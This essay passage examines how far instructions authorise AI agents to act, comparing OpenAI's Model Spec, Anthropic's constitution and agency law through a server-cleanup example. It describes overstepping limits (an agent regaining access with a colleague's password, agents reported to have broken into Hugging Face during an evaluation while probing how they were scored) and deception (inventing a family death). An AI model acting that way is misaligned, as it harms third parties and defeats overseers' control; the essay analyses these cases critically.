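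OpenAI's rule on the *scope of autonomy* is stricter and requires the agent and the user to share an understanding of which subgoals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when the agent must stop for approval. Sometimes the product makes this clear, as when a user switches on a setting that applies code changes automatically. For a bigger task, the agent proposes a scope. For example, before booking a business trip to London, it lists the flights, the hotel, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit, and asks the user to confirm. The agent may not go beyond the agreed scope, even if doing so seems to be in the user's best interest. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports the same example and the same limit in the 2026 version.

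Another example in Clubic's report shows that even a necessary means may be forbidden. A user tells the model to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means, but customer service will make an exception only for bereaved travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family, even though that might work. It has to admit that it has failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay. According to thezvi, the new version also tells models not to get round a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. The server agent therefore couldn't have a second agent delete the folders.

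If the agent strictly waits for permission and nobody answers before six, the import fails, even if the colleagues would gladly have given up their folders. But the agent shouldn't ask about everything, because users who have to confirm every trivial step may get into the habit of approving whatever appears, as OpenAI warned. The agent can make a failed import less likely by asking as soon as it sees that it will be 80 GB short, while people still have time to reply.

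Techzine's *Anthropic publishes new constitution for AI model Claude* reports that Claude may not take actions that a user has explicitly prohibited. The administrator never mentioned the folders, so this rule doesn't cover them. The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 also rules out, when the stakes are high, actions that Claude's principals would prohibit if asked. But the colleagues aren't principals, so this rule doesn't protect their files if the administrator wouldn't mind losing them. Claude then has to rely on the constitution's more general guidance on ethical conduct.

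### Unclear instructions and new facts

The server agent could also doubt whether to delete the administrator's own logs, since she may still need some of them. The October 2025 Spec has a similar example, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the model deletes all the files. OpenAI told agents to minimise the expected irreversible costs of a misunderstanding when it is unclear what a user wants. For instance, an agent asked to delete old promotional emails should offer to archive them instead. Unlike the desk robot, the server agent has a similar option. It could move the logs to another disk, which would free the same space and give the administrator time to object.

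Anthropic's wording is different. TechBriefly's *Anthropic revises Claude's constitution with 80 new pages of AI ethics* (2026) quotes the constitution as directing Claude to identify "the most plausible interpretation of what its principals want", which isn't always the safest one. If there is a 90% chance that the administrator has finished with the logs, deleting them fits the most likely reading of her instruction, while moving them guards against the 10% chance that she hasn't. In the January text, Anthropic also asks for special caution about destructive actions, and says that stopping to confirm is most likely to be worthwhile just before one. The two companies' rules would probably lead to the same behaviour in this case.

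The new Model Spec distinguishes predicting what a person will decide from having that person's decision. In passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI argues that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases nobody foresaw, while one that privately decides what people "really" want replaces their judgment with its own. The model may point out consequences a user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of her decision as her actual decision. An assistance-game robot does act on such predictions. The desk robot, for example, stops asking once it is confident enough. In the folders case, the agent needs the colleagues' actual agreement, even if it is 99% sure they would give it.

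A relevant fact may also turn up after the agent has started. In another of the new examples, a user wants chicken pad thai from any nearby restaurant, and an old order confirmation shows that the user has a severe peanut allergy. The model should ask whether the user would like a note about the allergy on the order, rather than ignore it or disclose it to the restaurant without asking. Clubic describes an agent that may pay a supplier's regular invoices under $5,000 without asking, but must stop if there is a problem with the bank details. In both cases, the instruction covers this kind of action in general, but the new fact casts doubt on whether it covers the particular order or payment.

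A new instruction can also leave an agent unsure whether an earlier one still applies. Suppose a user has asked the model to keep him from ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a lava cake. The model checks with him first and orders the cake if he confirms. If he wants cupcakes for his child's class, it doesn't need to ask. thezvi would prefer to let users make such restrictions harder to override. Similarly, if the administrator said "leave the backup alone" at midnight and "free the space" at five, the agent should also check before it stops the backup.

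### Implied authority in the law of agency

Courts have long had to decide how far an instruction entitles a human agent to act. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) summarises the American law on this; it isn't a statute, but it often guides courts. Under section 2.02, an agent has *actual authority* to do what the principal's words or conduct specify or imply. It also covers acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands those objectives when deciding how to act.

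If the agent knows what the principal meant by an instruction, that meaning applies. Otherwise, the agent should interpret the instruction as a reasonable person in its position would, given its duty of loyalty and the circumstances of which it has *notice*. People have notice of facts they know, have reason to know, or should know to fulfil a duty.

Like the transmission principle, this rule connects ends to means, but it authorizes the agent to take the means rather than requiring it to, and only as far as the agent can reasonably believe the principal wants. The rule also depends on the agent's information, as the requirement on the miners' rescuer did. But an agent that carelessly overlooks something can't use not knowing it as an excuse.

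Suppose a human assistant is clearing the server. At midnight, she has authority to delete the old logs. At three, she finds a message from the company's auditors, who need them. The administrator hasn't withdrawn the instruction, but the assistant can no longer reasonably believe that the administrator wants the logs deleted, so her authority has lapsed. Section 8.11 also requires agents to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts the principal would want to know, so the assistant should keep the logs and tell the administrator about the auditors.

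Even full authority from the administrator wouldn't settle what happens to the folders, because actual authority concerns only the relationship between an agent and a principal. Under section 7.01, agents who wrongfully damage someone else's property are liable to the owner even if they were following the principal's instructions. Neither agency law nor a planning-based account establishes the colleagues' rights, which come from property law, contracts or the company's own rules.

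### Whether the law applies to AI systems

Strictly speaking, the Restatement's rules on authority and loyalty don't apply to an AI agent. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons, and a comment on section 1.04 treats computer programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them. So the server agent has no legal authority or legal duty of loyalty. If it destroys the folders, the colleagues have to seek a remedy from the administrator, the company or the developer.

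In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia similarly held Air Canada liable after the airline's website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Some legal scholars nonetheless use agency law as a model for AI agents. In *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), Mark Riedl and Deven Desai observe that lawyers and computer scientists both have well-developed ways of dealing with underspecified instructions, but argue that computer scientists have paid too little attention to loyalty and to the third parties an agent deals with. The server example illustrates this, since the goal-based accounts can explain everything in it except what the agent owes the colleagues.

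Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) also draws on agency law to identify problems with AI agents, such as how much discretion they have and how loyal they are. But Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and penalties will work on systems that operate at great speed and scale and whose decisions nobody can interpret.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) regard AI programs as having no intentions, so they propose judging them by objective standards such as reasonable care, and holding the people and organisations that use them to those standards. Using an AI agent instead of a human one should not reduce the care anyone owes. On this approach, the law can protect the colleagues without giving the server agent any duties of its own.

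*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues, goes further. It proposes that developers design AI agents to obey a broad set of laws, even when their principals tell them to do otherwise. It also argues that the law could impose duties directly on AI agents without granting them rights or full legal personhood. The paper warns of "AI henchmen", which would be loyal to their principals but willing to break the law for them. A human employee may refuse an illegal order out of conscience or fear of prison, and a company that replaces its staff with obedient software removes that check. The company can be held liable only after the harm is done, and only if someone can prove the case.

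This proposal is difficult to apply because laws differ between countries and many offences depend on the offender's intent, which is hard to establish for an AI system. It covers the agent's own conduct, not how the agent responds to other people's crimes. The October 2025 Model Spec barred models from enforcing the law, and a law-following agent could comply with that by refusing an illegal order without reporting the person who gave it.

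Such an agent would refuse to delete the folders on the server if the deletion were unlawful. But the company may own everything on the disk, and then the deletion might be legal. In that case, only an understanding among colleagues would protect the folders, and someone would still have to tell the agent about it.

### Access without permission

The company could remove the agent's access to the folders instead of relying on its restraint. The agent then couldn't delete them, so they would be fixed, like the deadline, and considering only the agent's goal and what it controls would give the right answer. OpenAI compared its scope rule to the security principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access it needs.

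This works only if the agent cannot get the access back. If it can find a colleague's password, it can control the folders again, and using the password becomes another means to the goal. The agent therefore needs permission to gain new access as well as to use existing access. The October 2025 Spec listed expanding permissions among the side effects to control, and prohibited hacking and acquiring resources without explicit authorisation.

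AI agents have already taken actions that nobody authorised. In August 2026, OpenAI and the AI evaluation organisation METR reported that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* places the October revision of OpenAI's Model Spec in the context of the scrutiny that followed. A root-level rule in the revision requires a model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the document.
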